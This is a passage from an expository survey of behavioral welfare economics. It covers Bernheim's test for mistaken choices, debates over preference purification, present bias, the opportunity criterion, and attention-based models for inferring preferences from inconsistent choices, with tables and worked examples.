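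In an early version of the study, Ambuehl and colleagues found that a lesson on compound interest significantly improved people's test scores and appeared to counteract the usual tendency to underestimate compounding. People also said they were using what they had learned, but the quality of their choices did not improve. Bernheim reports that the motivational parts of the lesson had changed people's behavior and the substance had not, so the change was indiscriminate. A lesson that makes everyone willing to pay $3 more for A helps Norman, but it harms a woman who was already willing to pay the $20 that A is worth to her.

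In the published version of their study, Ambuehl and colleagues compare two lessons, only one of which included practice and feedback. The lessons did equally well on the usual measures, test scores and whether behavior moves in the expected direction. But only the one with practice and feedback was found to reduce the average bias in people's choices. An analyst who treats every choice made after a lesson as informed would have missed this difference.

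People can also pass a comprehension test and still choose badly. Bernheim and colleagues measured how often this happens in an experiment with 999 people recruited online. Some tasks had an objectively right answer because they involved no risk and one option paid more, such as a choice between $14 and "0.5 × $30". Just before choosing, two of the three groups filled in a table of what each option would pay. In these groups, 97 percent of the choices that followed a correct table were right, compared with 65 percent of those that followed an incorrect one. But about a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correct table. These errors tended to favor the option that needed no calculation, so some participants may have distrusted their arithmetic.

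For most real decisions, the analyst also has to guess which facts affect people's choices. Some people choose between gambles by comparing average payoffs, and others don't. If the analyst doesn't test whether people understand the average, she will miss errors in the first group, but if she does, she will find misunderstandings in the second group that didn't affect their choices.

### What people notice and remember

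People can know a fact and fail to use it, in which case the analyst needs evidence about attention and memory. If eye tracking showed that the voter who favors names near the top of the ballot never looked at the lower names, and he could not recall them afterwards, he was in effect choosing from a shorter list than the real one. If the order of names matters only on ballots with three or more, the analyst could use just his choices between two names, without working out exactly how longer lists mislead him. But those choices alone may produce a circular ranking.

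An analyst can test a person's memory even when nobody knows which choice is right. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. Nobody knows her true chance of passing, and she may value money differently if she fails. But when asked what share of her past science tests she passed, she says 70 percent, and the correct figure is 90 percent. Once reminded of her actual record, she would pay $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, the analyst can exclude the $60 choice and keep the $80 one. If Norma turns down the security at $70 because of her faulty memory, she loses $10.

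A study of sales taxes by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft shows how this kind of argument can fall short. Shoppers bought less when the shelf price included the tax than when the cashier added it at the register. The researchers also surveyed shoppers leaving the store and found that they knew about the tax. Bernheim therefore objects that the researchers assume, rather than prove, that shoppers mistakenly overlook a tax that isn't on the label. To prove it, they would have to show that shoppers don't think of the tax when they choose. Otherwise, shoppers may buy less because they dislike handing money to the government and the label makes them think about it.

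### Complexity, doubt and regret

Norman is more likely to misunderstand asset A than asset B because A's description is more complicated. But he may still understand A, so the complexity is only a reason to check whether he made a mistake.

Some economists try to identify mistakes in complex decisions with a method that Bernheim and colleagues call pattern matching. They build a task that resembles the original decision but has an objectively right answer. If people's mistakes in that task follow the same pattern as their choices in the original decision, the economists conclude that those choices are probably mistakes too.

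Bernheim and colleagues applied this approach to people's reluctance to take small gambles. They set the payoffs so that someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safe option half the time. Participants took it 76 percent of the time. In the matching tasks, which replaced the gamble with a sum to calculate, they chose the corresponding option 64 percent of the time, although it was right only half the time. This suggests that avoiding small gambles is an error, but some participants had mistaken the matching tasks for gambles, and the pattern was much weaker in choices that people had properly understood.

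Participants had also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and these ratings suggest instead that taking the gamble was the error. Participants took the safe option 43 percent of the time when their confidence was below 50, compared with 78 percent otherwise. In a follow-up with 600 people, the researchers asked participants why they had not been fully confident. They often answered that the gamble might turn out badly or that the two options seemed about equally good, and neither reason means that they had chosen badly.

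Regret is similarly ambiguous. Suppose Norma opens the yellow box, sees the pears, and says she wishes she had picked the apples. She may have forgotten about the pears, or she may have known about them and changed her mind. Anyone who treats her regret as proof of a mistake favors her later view over her earlier one without giving a reason. If she says she had forgotten the pears and would have taken the red box had she remembered, her statement is evidence for both parts of Bernheim's test. Her account of her memory is more useful than her regret, because a gambler who knew the odds may regret a losing bet just as much.

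### Choosing between one's own choices

Another approach is to show people that their choices conflict and let them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, using six consistency rules from the theory of choice. One rule is transitivity, and another is that someone who picks a lottery from a menu of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed.

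Participants in the experiment first saw each rule illustrated with colored circles and decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves. Next, they made 33 lottery choices in which people tend to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the lotteries they had picked. They could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment. To check whether people were just going along with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A".

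About 85 percent of participants endorsed each of the standard rules, and about 10 percent endorsed each opposite. People who had endorsed a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what people did about the conflicts, and includes results from a later online experiment with 500 people that tested only the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which of the two a person prefers.

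| Rule endorsed and then broken | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

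Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a rule violation that a person would not maintain once she fully understood the rule and her choices. By that definition, the laboratory results suggest that nearly half of the violations were mistaken lottery choices. The comparison with the opposite rules makes this more convincing, because people mostly dropped those rules when they revised.

The online results are weaker. People revised their choices to fit the independence axiom exactly as often as they revised them to fit its opposite, so some may have been deferring to whichever rule they were shown. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Above-average scorers did the two about equally often. If revising to fit the axiom reflected better understanding, we would expect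 above-average scorers to favor it more than below-average scorers did. There is little other evidence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 on whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

Letting people choose among their own choices also raises a logical problem. Suppose someone's choices in frames f and g conflict, and an analyst asks her which should stand. Bernheim and Taubinsky observe that her answer is itself a choice, with its own frame. She may pick f when the analyst asks one way and g when he asks another. He would need a further choice to decide between those answers, but that choice would also have a frame, and so on without end.

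Nielsen and Rehbeck stop the regress by assuming that revised choices are better because people have strictly more information when they make them. This is a good reason to trust the later choice if the person had not noticed the conflict or had not understood the rule. But it depends on the extra information, so if she already understood everything relevant, asking her again only adds another choice to the ones that conflict.

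### Present bias

The hard case is the woman who prefers 15 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday when she chooses on Monday, but prefers the 10 when she chooses on Tuesday. She knows the amounts and dates on both days, so no factual question would reveal a misunderstanding. By Bernheim's test, neither choice is a mistake, and both stay in the domain.

Many economists would nevertheless judge her welfare by the long-run criterion, which is the beta-delta formula with beta set to 1. By this criterion she is better off with the 15. One argument for it is that on Tuesday she still wants to wait but can't make herself do it. This weakness of will would be an optimization failure. Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that the argument assumes she has the same objective on both days. Her objective may change when a reward is within reach, in which case an analyst who calls her weak-willed is objecting to what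 she wants. If she says on Monday that she wishes she had more self-control, she is still only judging Tuesday's choice in advance.

Present-biased people can make mistakes that the test does detect. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people who foresee their own impatience from those who don't. Someone who puts off a pension form every day because she is sure she will fill it in tomorrow has a false belief about what will happen if she waits. If she has put it off often enough to know better, her false belief is a characterization failure. Correcting it might lead her to fill in the form, but would not show that her impatience is a mistake.

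A better argument for the long-run criterion is that choices made in advance are more coherent. Suppose the rewards are 10 on Tuesday, 16 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, with β still at 0.6 and δ at 1. On any day before Tuesday, the woman ranks them by size. But when one of the rewards is available immediately, her choices run in a circle:

- On Tuesday, she takes the 10 rather than wait for 16 on Wednesday, which is worth 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 to her.
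- On Wednesday, she takes the 16 rather than wait for 20 on Thursday, which is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12.
- On Tuesday, she waits for 20 on Thursday, which is worth 12, rather than take the 10.

Unlike the choices she makes on the spot, the choices she makes in advance fit a single ranking, so an analyst who wants one ranking for all dates has a reason to use her advance choices.

This does not show that the choices made in advance are right. Her Tuesday choices, taken alone, also fit a single ranking, with the 20 first, the 10 second and the 16 last, so an analyst could get coherence by keeping only those. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which people's decisions depended on the weather at the time. A person's rainy-day choices might all agree with each other, and so might her sunny-day choices, without either set being mistaken. And if people consistently misjudge rewards that are still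 far off, the choices they make in advance will all agree and contain the same error.

Bernheim takes this last possibility seriously. Perhaps people are happiest living in the moment and over-intellectualize when they plan for the future. The beta-delta model is equally consistent with this account, in which Tuesday's choice is the better one. He points out that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people near death tend to regret having worked too much and seen too little of their families. He wonders whether economists who favor the long-run criterion are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. By his own standard, deathbed regret is poor evidence, since relying on it favors a later view over an earlier one. But he needs only to show that the case for Monday's choice is incomplete, and he doesn't claim that Tuesday's is right.

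Bernheim does not accept the long-run criterion, but he still considers drug addiction a problem, because he thinks there is separate evidence of characterization failure in that case. He and Rangel set out the argument in 2004. The brain's mesolimbic dopamine system learns which cues tend to come before rewards. Addictive drugs make this system malfunction, so that it exaggerates the connection. A user who comes across something associated with the drug therefore chooses on the basis of a false forecast, much as Norma chooses on the basis of a false memory. If he would choose differently when no such cue is present, his choice also meets the second condition.

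A drug user might describe the drug's effects accurately and take it anyway, so the evidence of a mistake is less direct than a wrong answer on a test. His choice counts as a mistake only if a faulty signal in the brain can amount to a misunderstanding even when what he says is correct. The argument also depends on what addictive drugs do to a particular brain system, and Bernheim concludes that it does not extend to everyone who chooses differently when a reward is close.

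## Whether true preferences lie beneath inconsistent choices

Bernheim's definition of a mistake doesn't depend on true preferences, but many behavioral economists still rely on them. When someone's choices conflict, these economists try to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and judge her welfare by that. This approach is called preference purification, a term that comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It can work only if people have true preferences to recover.

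Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no general reason to think true preferences lie beneath inconsistent choices. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, households often pay more than they need to for the same energy because the tariffs are complicated, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. But in that case economists can rank the options correctly by price.

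In other cases, nothing outside the person's mind shows which choice reflects a true preference. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

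### Cake or fruit

The best-known case comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. A cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently, and she wants to arrange the counter so that they are better off by their own judgment. Suppose one customer, Joe, takes the cream cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is. He sees both and correctly understands how each will affect him. The director wants to know which one he truly prefers.

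Sunstein and Thaler ask what Joe would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these and is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula turned these facts into a single correct answer, he could calculate it, but nobody has produced such a formula. If his reasoning leaves the two unranked, he still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and he can give in to it without breaking any rule of reasoning. His choice may therefore depend on the display too, in which case the director still can't use it to decide which food to put at the front.

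If a fully rational being must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. The director has no way to find out what that ranking would be, and it would be odd to say that it had been Joe's preference all along.

The argument has five steps:

1. To guide the director, Joe's true preferences must rank cake and fruit the same way in every frame.
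2. These preferences are Joe's own judgments, so they cannot borrow their consistency from an outside fact such as a price.
3. Joe must therefore have a capacity to reason his way to a consistent ranking when nothing interferes. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent.
4. Psychologists have no account of such a capacity, and sound reasoning may leave some options unranked.
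5. So economists cannot assume that true preferences exist, and a choice that changes with the frame need not contain an error.

Critics argue that purifying preferences makes sense only if people are built as though they had a rational agent inside them and ordinary psychology distorted its choices. A psychologist can explain Joe's choice of lunch by describing how the display directs his attention and how attention affects the weight he gives to health and pleasure. The explanation is no better if the psychologist also calls one pattern of attention "correct".

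A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system evolved later and seems mainly to help the automatic one when it runs into difficulty. The reflective system need not be able to make every decision by itself, let alone make them all consistently. They allow that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, but Joe is not struggling with anything.

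### Savage corrects himself

The statistician Leonard Savage once purified his own preferences. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later rewrote all four as prizes on a hundred lottery tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
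| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences violate the independence axiom of his own theory. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and the choice on the other eleven tickets is the same in both pairs. So he asked himself the simpler question of whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, and he concluded that he had been wrong to prefer Gamble 4.

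Infante and colleagues point out that Savage resolved the conflict between his two choices by making a third. He felt surer of the third choice, which is a fair reason for him to follow it. But this does not show that he had preferred Gamble 3 all along, much less that everyone who chooses as he first did prefers it.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed to make this kind of correction by formula. They had in mind a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor first fits a model in which the patient treats a probability p as if it were some other number, w(p). Allais's pattern can arise if

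w(1.00) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10),

so that the step from near-certainty to certainty counts for more than an equal step lower down. The doctor then replaces w(p) with p and chooses as the corrected model recommends.

This treats the patient as someone with false beliefs about probabilities. But people who face Allais's gambles have just read the probabilities and could state them correctly if asked. The model describes them as choosing *as if* they held false beliefs, which doesn't mean that they hold them. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor uses the formula only to remove inconsistencies from the data so that she can reach a decision. They call this regularization, and the doctor can do it without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted.

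### Preferences as evidence

Hausman defends purification. He regards preferences as evidence of well-being, but he does not equate satisfying them with well-being. People usually know a good deal about what benefits them, so their rankings are informative as long as they are thinking of their own interests, have the facts and their judgment is not distorted. Economists purify preferences to make this evidence usable in more cases.

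Hausman rejects step 3. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so Joe would rather have the fruit. This inference uses ordinary facts about Joe and does not seem to require an inner agent.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health and his looks, but also about small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks one can keep them too slavishly. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and attending to his waistline, but at the counter he is hungry and weighs these concerns differently. If he had arrived without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments shows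 his true self would not help, since his answer would also depend on the frame in which he gave it.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on regret alone. It is weaker if Joe says at the counter, with the cake already on his tray, that he wishes he were taking the fruit. Then his two judgments agree, and only his action conflicts with them. Infante and colleagues describe a Joe who does not say this, and the director would need to find out which Joe she is serving.

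Hausman has since moved closer to his critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2025), he says that the idea of purified preferences conflicts with behavioral economists' finding that people construct their preferences when they face a choice. He still thinks outsiders can tell when someone is choosing badly, but he defends a different standard for judging this.

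### Judgments made on the spot

If people construct their preferences as they choose, it is hard to say what a true preference would be. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out a dilemma. If true preferences are actual states of mind that fail to show up in behavior, then everyone who makes Allais's choices is acting against her own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are instead the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, if Thoma knew everything that is publicly known, she might no longer want to read or learn, but that has no bearing on whether she should read today. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, adds that satisfying the preferences of someone's perfectly rational self might leave the actual person indifferent or even upset.

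Bernheim accepts that people construct their preferences. On his account, a person has attitudes toward various features of her options and combines them into an overall judgment only when she has to choose. She may combine them differently in another frame, and both judgments are hers. An economist can respect both without supposing that a truer one lies underneath.

So Bernheim rejects step 1. His framework can guide the director without a complete ranking. P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, and both are maximal. But if Joe would never take a stale slice of cake when a fresh one is available, P* ranks the fresh slice above the stale one, and the director knows to put out the fresh one.

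Infante and colleagues nevertheless group Bernheim and Rangel with the purifiers. Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices that people make when their reasoning is impaired, and they rank two options only when the remaining choices agree. Infante and colleagues find this criterion "rather unhelpful" if no choices are discarded, because the planner must then accept whatever ambiguity is left.

Bernheim answers the first complaint by saying that his two-part test for mistakes does not require the remaining choices to be consistent. On the second, he says that an incomplete ranking still puts bounds on a policy's effects, like the $3 and $5 in the earlier example, and that these bounds can be enough to act on. Sugden concedes that cost-benefit analysis might use imprecise preferences to produce imprecise measures.

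The first complaint fits some of what Bernheim and Rangel originally wrote. They wanted to exclude situations that impair a person's ability to do what she desires, which assumes she has a desire that her choice fails to express. Bernheim later dropped that assumption and tested only for misunderstanding. Thoma concludes that this later version of the framework withstands Sugden's criticism, provided that economists stop treating preferences as constituting welfare and start from people's more basic judgments about ends.

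### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden accepts all five steps and concludes that economists should stop ranking lunches. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he ranks sets of options instead. His opportunity criterion, in its simplest form, is that a person is better placed with menu Y than with menu X if Y contains everything in X and something more. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he holds that opportunity comes before welfare in his kind of theory, which asks what rules each citizen could accept as in her own interest. He advises citizens rather than a planner, and citizens who know that their choices depend on the frame may still want others to respect those choices.

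Suppose Joe has $6 to spend, a slice of cake costs $3 and a piece of fruit costs $2. He can afford seven combinations, including buying nothing. If cake falls to $2, he can afford those seven and three more, so his opportunities have grown. We can say this without knowing what he likes or whether his preferences are consistent. If fruit also rises to $3, he gains the option of three slices of cake but loses the option of three pieces of fruit, compared with the original prices. Neither this set nor the original contains the other, so the criterion does not rank them. It also does not rank the director's two displays, because they offer the same food at the same prices.

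The criterion does worse with misunderstandings. Norma, for example, gets apples if she can have only the red box of fruit. If she is also offered the yellow box, she takes it because she misremembers the pears inside as bananas. The criterion counts this as an improvement because her menu has grown, although she would undo it if she looked inside. Telling her what is in the boxes doesn't count as an improvement, because her menu stays the same.

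Sugden can say that an opportunity is valuable even if the person uses it badly. This seems right when Joe takes the cake, but it is much less convincing for Norma, who mistakenly thinks she has an opportunity to eat bananas. Sugden does object to sellers who deceive or confuse their customers. That objection is sensible, but it does not follow from comparing menus, and it does not apply to Norma because nobody has deceived her.

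The criterion also leaves out people's wishes to limit their own options. On Monday, the present-biased woman might be glad if someone took away Tuesday's smaller reward, but the criterion would count that as a loss.

### Whether inconsistency is an error

Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, agrees with Sugden that planners are too quick to see mistakes, and adds the argument that a frame can change what an option is worth to the chooser. Food at the front of a counter may seem fresher, or its position may lead Joe to think about how it would go with the rest of his meal. In Allais's problem, a sure $500,000 also brings freedom from worry, which no other gamble offers. Both of a person's conflicting choices can then be right in the settings where she makes them. Oliver calls the mistake of treating one of them as an error the "error error".

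He has some evidence. Slovic and Tversky explained Allais's paradox to people whose choices fitted it, and they generally did not want to change their choices. Lichtenstein found the same with people who chose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Oliver adds that if such reversals came from confusion, they would go in both directions, but they mostly go in one. This last argument is weak, because confusion can also produce errors that mostly go in one direction. For example, people who don't understand compound interest nearly all underestimate it.

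If Joe takes the cake because he thinks the front row is fresher, but the kitchen made everything at the same time, he has misunderstood his options. Oliver would accept this, because he agrees with Bernheim about clear misunderstandings. His own example is a British shop that orders shoes from abroad without realizing that the sizes are American. He also agrees with Bernheim that Sugden's framework should consider whether people understand their choices. But he suspects that such misunderstandings are less common than cases in which neither choice is wrong.

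Much of this disagreement comes down to three values that an economist may want to uphold:

- Normative individualism: x is better for Joe than y only if he would choose x over y in at least one frame, and x is better if he would choose it in every frame.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for Joe does not depend on the frame.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each frame, what Joe chooses there is better for him there.

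If Joe always chose the same lunch, normative individualism would imply both consumer sovereignty and context-independence, and economists could hold all three values without noticing that they differ. Once his choice depends on the display, consumer sovereignty and context-independence conflict. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front and fruit is better when fruit is at the front. Context-independence does not allow what is better for him to change with the display. Normative individualism is compatible with judging either lunch better, since he chooses each one under some display.

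Sunstein and Thaler keep context-independence and overrule one of Joe's choices. Bernheim and Rangel also keep it, but they avoid overruling Joe by dropping the assumption that one of the two lunches must be better for him. Oliver leans toward consumer sovereignty, with an exception for misunderstandings. Sugden would let Joe have whichever lunch he picks, without claiming that it is the better one.

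## Inferring welfare with and without a model of the decision process

To judge which lunch is better for Joe, economists can assume a process that turns his preferences into choices, then work backwards from his choices to his preferences. Bernheim calls this approach behavioral revealed preference. Like ordinary revealed preference, it starts from what people choose, but it allows for mistakes in how they turn preferences into choices.

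Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, consider shops and websites that highlight some of their products. They assume that highlighting gives a product a bonus in the customer's eyes and changes nothing else. If the front of the counter affects Joe in the same way, then whenever he takes a dish from the back over one at the front, he must prefer the dish he takes. He never does this with cake and fruit, so the two displays don't show which he prefers. But if the director put both dishes at the back, neither would get a bonus, and Joe would take the one he prefers. P* would still leave cake and fruit unranked, because the new display would only add a third choice to the two that conflict.

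### From displayed rankings to a true one

In Rubinstein and Salant's general framework, a person has one true ranking, ≻, which reflects his welfare. A distortion function D gives, for each possible true ranking, all the rankings that he might display in one situation or another. The analyst keeps a candidate ≻ if

every ranking he has displayed is in D(≻).

If no candidate survives, the analyst has assumed the wrong process. If several survive, she can rely only on the comparisons they share.

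Suppose a man looks at options a, b and c in alphabetical order and takes the first that is good enough, a procedure that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If none is good enough, he takes the best. On Mondays his choices fit the ranking c, a, b, and on Fridays they fit a, c, b. P* leaves a and c unranked, but the model ranks c first. On Mondays he sees a before c and still takes c, so a was not good enough and c must be better. On Fridays he stops at a because his standards are lower.

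The same data can refute a different process. Suppose the man cannot go back, and takes the last option if nothing is good enough. He takes c from the full list on Monday, so neither a nor b was good enough. He should then take b when offered only a and b, but he takes a.

A person's true ranking may be one he never expresses. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a voter who ranks three parties Left, Center, Right on one occasion and Center, Right, Left on another. If his errors only swap two neighboring parties, his true ranking must be Center, Left, Right. His first answer swaps the top two parties, and his second swaps the bottom two. P* would rank only Center above Right.

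A model can even reverse a comparison on which all of someone's answers agree. Suppose a man ranks four options c, b, a, d and later d, b, a, c. P* ranks b above a because he does so both times. But suppose also that anyone who reverses two options far apart in his true ranking reverses everything between them. Rubinstein and Salant show that both answers then fit only if a and b lie between c and d in the true ranking. One of the answers must reverse c and d, so it must also reverse a and b, which means that a is really better than b.

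The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about errors. An analyst would need strong independent evidence for that assumption before telling the man that he ranks a and b wrongly every time.

### Options that go unnoticed

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies a shopper who has a single ranking but does not notice everything on offer. Marketing researchers call the options she notices her consideration set. From a menu S, she chooses the option she ranks highest in her consideration set Γ(S).

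The analyst cannot infer anything from this alone. He could always claim that she noticed only what she took, and then any ranking would fit her choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one assumption about attention:

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x).

Removing an option that a person had not noticed does not change what she notices. So if removing an option she did not take changes her choice, she must have noticed that option. Since she took something else, she likes what she took better.

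Suppose she picks x from {x, y, z}, y from {x, y} and z from {x, z}.

1. Removing y from the full menu changes her choice from x to z. She must have noticed y on the full menu, so she prefers x to y.
2. Removing z from the full menu changes her choice from x to y. She must have noticed z too, so she prefers x to z.
3. When she takes y from {x, y} or z from {x, z}, she must have overlooked x.

The model therefore ranks x above both y and z. P* cannot rank x against either, because she has taken x when y and z were available and has taken each of them when x was available. P* ranks whichever of y and z she takes from that pair above the other, but the model leaves the two unranked because she may have overlooked one of them.

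The attention assumption holds for many ordinary habits. For example, a buyer who compares only the three cheapest suppliers will not change her shortlist when a more expensive one closes. The assumption also holds for someone who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting, because she could already have inspected any others she wanted to.

Masatlioglu and colleagues allow one exception to the argument about rational inspection, when the menu itself conveys information. The diner who orders steak tartare only when the restaurant also serves frog legs is using the menu this way. Suppose x is steak tartare, and only the full menu of three dishes suggests a good kitchen. The diner might then make exactly the choices in the example. We would infer from the model that he overlooked the steak tartare on the shorter menus, although he saw it and sensibly declined raw beef.

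### The supermarket shopper

In the example above, P* gives no answer where the model gives one. Masatlioglu and colleagues also construct a case in which P* gives the wrong answer. A supermarket sells up to four products in two aisles that hold two products each, and it fills the first aisle before using the second. Products y and z go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock, x does not fit in the same aisle as y, and t goes in the first aisle only if there is room left after the others. A customer whose true ranking is t, x, z, y visits only the first aisle and takes the best product there.

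She never takes x when y is in stock, because x is then in the second aisle. P* therefore ranks y above x, although she prefers x. The attention model infers her true preference from three of her choices. With all four products in stock, she takes z. When y sells out, x moves to the first aisle and she takes x instead, which shows that she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, she takes t, which shows that she prefers x to z. Together, these two preferences imply that she prefers x to y.

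Bernheim and Rangel reply that they would not take a choice at face value if the analyst knew that the chooser was mistaken about what was on the menu. But the analyst may not know this. With the model, the analyst can infer it from the choices themselves, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's approach requires someone to find out how the chooser shops.

In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) make the general case for inferring welfare from a model of how people decide when a policy maker observes inconsistent choices by people of limited rationality. They acknowledge that this approach has problems of its own. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, adopts their phrase for what the policy maker needs, a reliable "way to disrespect choice". With P*, the policy maker can disrespect a choice only by excluding it from the welfare-relevant domain, and nothing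 about the supermarket customer's choice of y over x, taken alone, suggests that he should exclude it.

A model of attention has a corresponding weakness, which is that we can infer preferences only from inconsistent choices. If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, removing an option she did not take never changes what she takes. She may be comparing every option or noticing only the one she picks, so we can infer nothing about her preferences from the model. P* would give a complete ranking in this case.

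### When two models disagree

A plausible alternative to the attention assumption is that anything a person notices on a large menu, she also notices on every smaller menu that contains it. Lleras, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay use this assumption in their model of overwhelming choice, in which a shopper may overlook a product on a crowded shelf but notice it when there are fewer products around it.

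This reverses the result for x, y and z. She took x from the full menu, so she noticed it there and must also have noticed it on the two smaller menus. She took y from one of those and z from the other, so she prefers both to x and must have overlooked them on the full menu. One model ranks x first and the other ranks it last, although both fit all three choices.

The overwhelming-choice model would also imply that the jam shopper, who takes nothing when he faces thirty flavors but takes strawberry when he faces two, prefers strawberry to nothing. He noticed the option of taking nothing on the large menu, so he must also have noticed it on the small one, where he chose strawberry.

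The table also includes the four-menu example that Bernheim and Rangel use, in which someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}.

| Method | Assumption | x against y and z | Four-menu example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Every choice in the domain deserves deference | Unranked | a above b, b above c |
| Limited attention | Removing an unnoticed option does not change what she notices | x above both | a above b |
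| Overwhelming choice | What she notices on a large menu, she notices on a smaller one | x below both | c above a |

In the four-menu example, P* ranks more pairs than either model does. Models can rank pairs that P* leaves unranked, but they also give reasons to doubt some choices that count as evidence of welfare under P*.

Bernheim sees a general dilemma for economists, who have to consider many possible decision processes to explain odd behavior but rule out most of them to infer preferences. Observing more choices could in principle separate many rival models, but he says behavior depends on context in such complicated ways that economists rarely abandon a theory in practice.

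### Salience or utility

Even if economists agreed on an equation that predicted every choice, they might still disagree about welfare. Bernheim gives the example of a person who considers only options whose u exceeds some threshold and takes the one with the highest s. Norman, now an economist, reads s as salience and u as utility, so he thinks people take the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Norma, also an economist, reads u as salience and s as utility, so she thinks people take the best option they notice.

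Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the labels. Let the threshold be 3.

| Dish | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 9 | 4 |
| Soup | 7 | 2 |
| Fruit | 5 | 8 |

Norman and Norma both predict that the customer takes the cake, or the fruit if the cake has run out. Norman thinks the customer is better off with the fruit, because it has the highest utility and the cake was only distracting him. Norma thinks the fruit is the worst of the three dishes, and that he takes it because he fails to notice the soup.

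The customer's choices are consistent. Ordinary revealed preference would rank the cake first, the fruit second and the soup third. Neither Norman nor Norma agrees with that ranking. Their daughter Felicity interprets s and u differently, as two sets of preferences that people struggle to reconcile.

Observing more choices cannot settle the argument, because all three expect the same choices. They would need other evidence, such as what the customer looked at. Masatlioglu and colleagues face a similar problem. They accept that what a shopper ignores may reflect her preferences, and that a policy maker who thinks so would need a more specific account of how she decides what to consider.

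### Beliefs about a coin

In some settings, an economist can separate error from preference more convincingly. The economists Botond Koszegi and Matthew Rabin model someone who bets on repeated flips of a fair coin and may commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. Bernheim cites their model as a good example of working backwards, because an analyst can in principle use the person's bets to recover both her beliefs and her attitude to risk.

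A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose bets on the first flip, before there is any run to mislead her, indicate that she cares only about the average payoff. After three heads, she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 on tails and one that pays $15 on heads. If p is the chance she gives to tails, then

10p = 15(1 − p), so p = 0.6.

The true chance is 0.5, so she has made a mistake, and the analyst can calculate its cost. She would take the $10 tails ticket, worth $5 on average, over a $14 heads ticket, worth $7 on average, which is an expected loss of $2.

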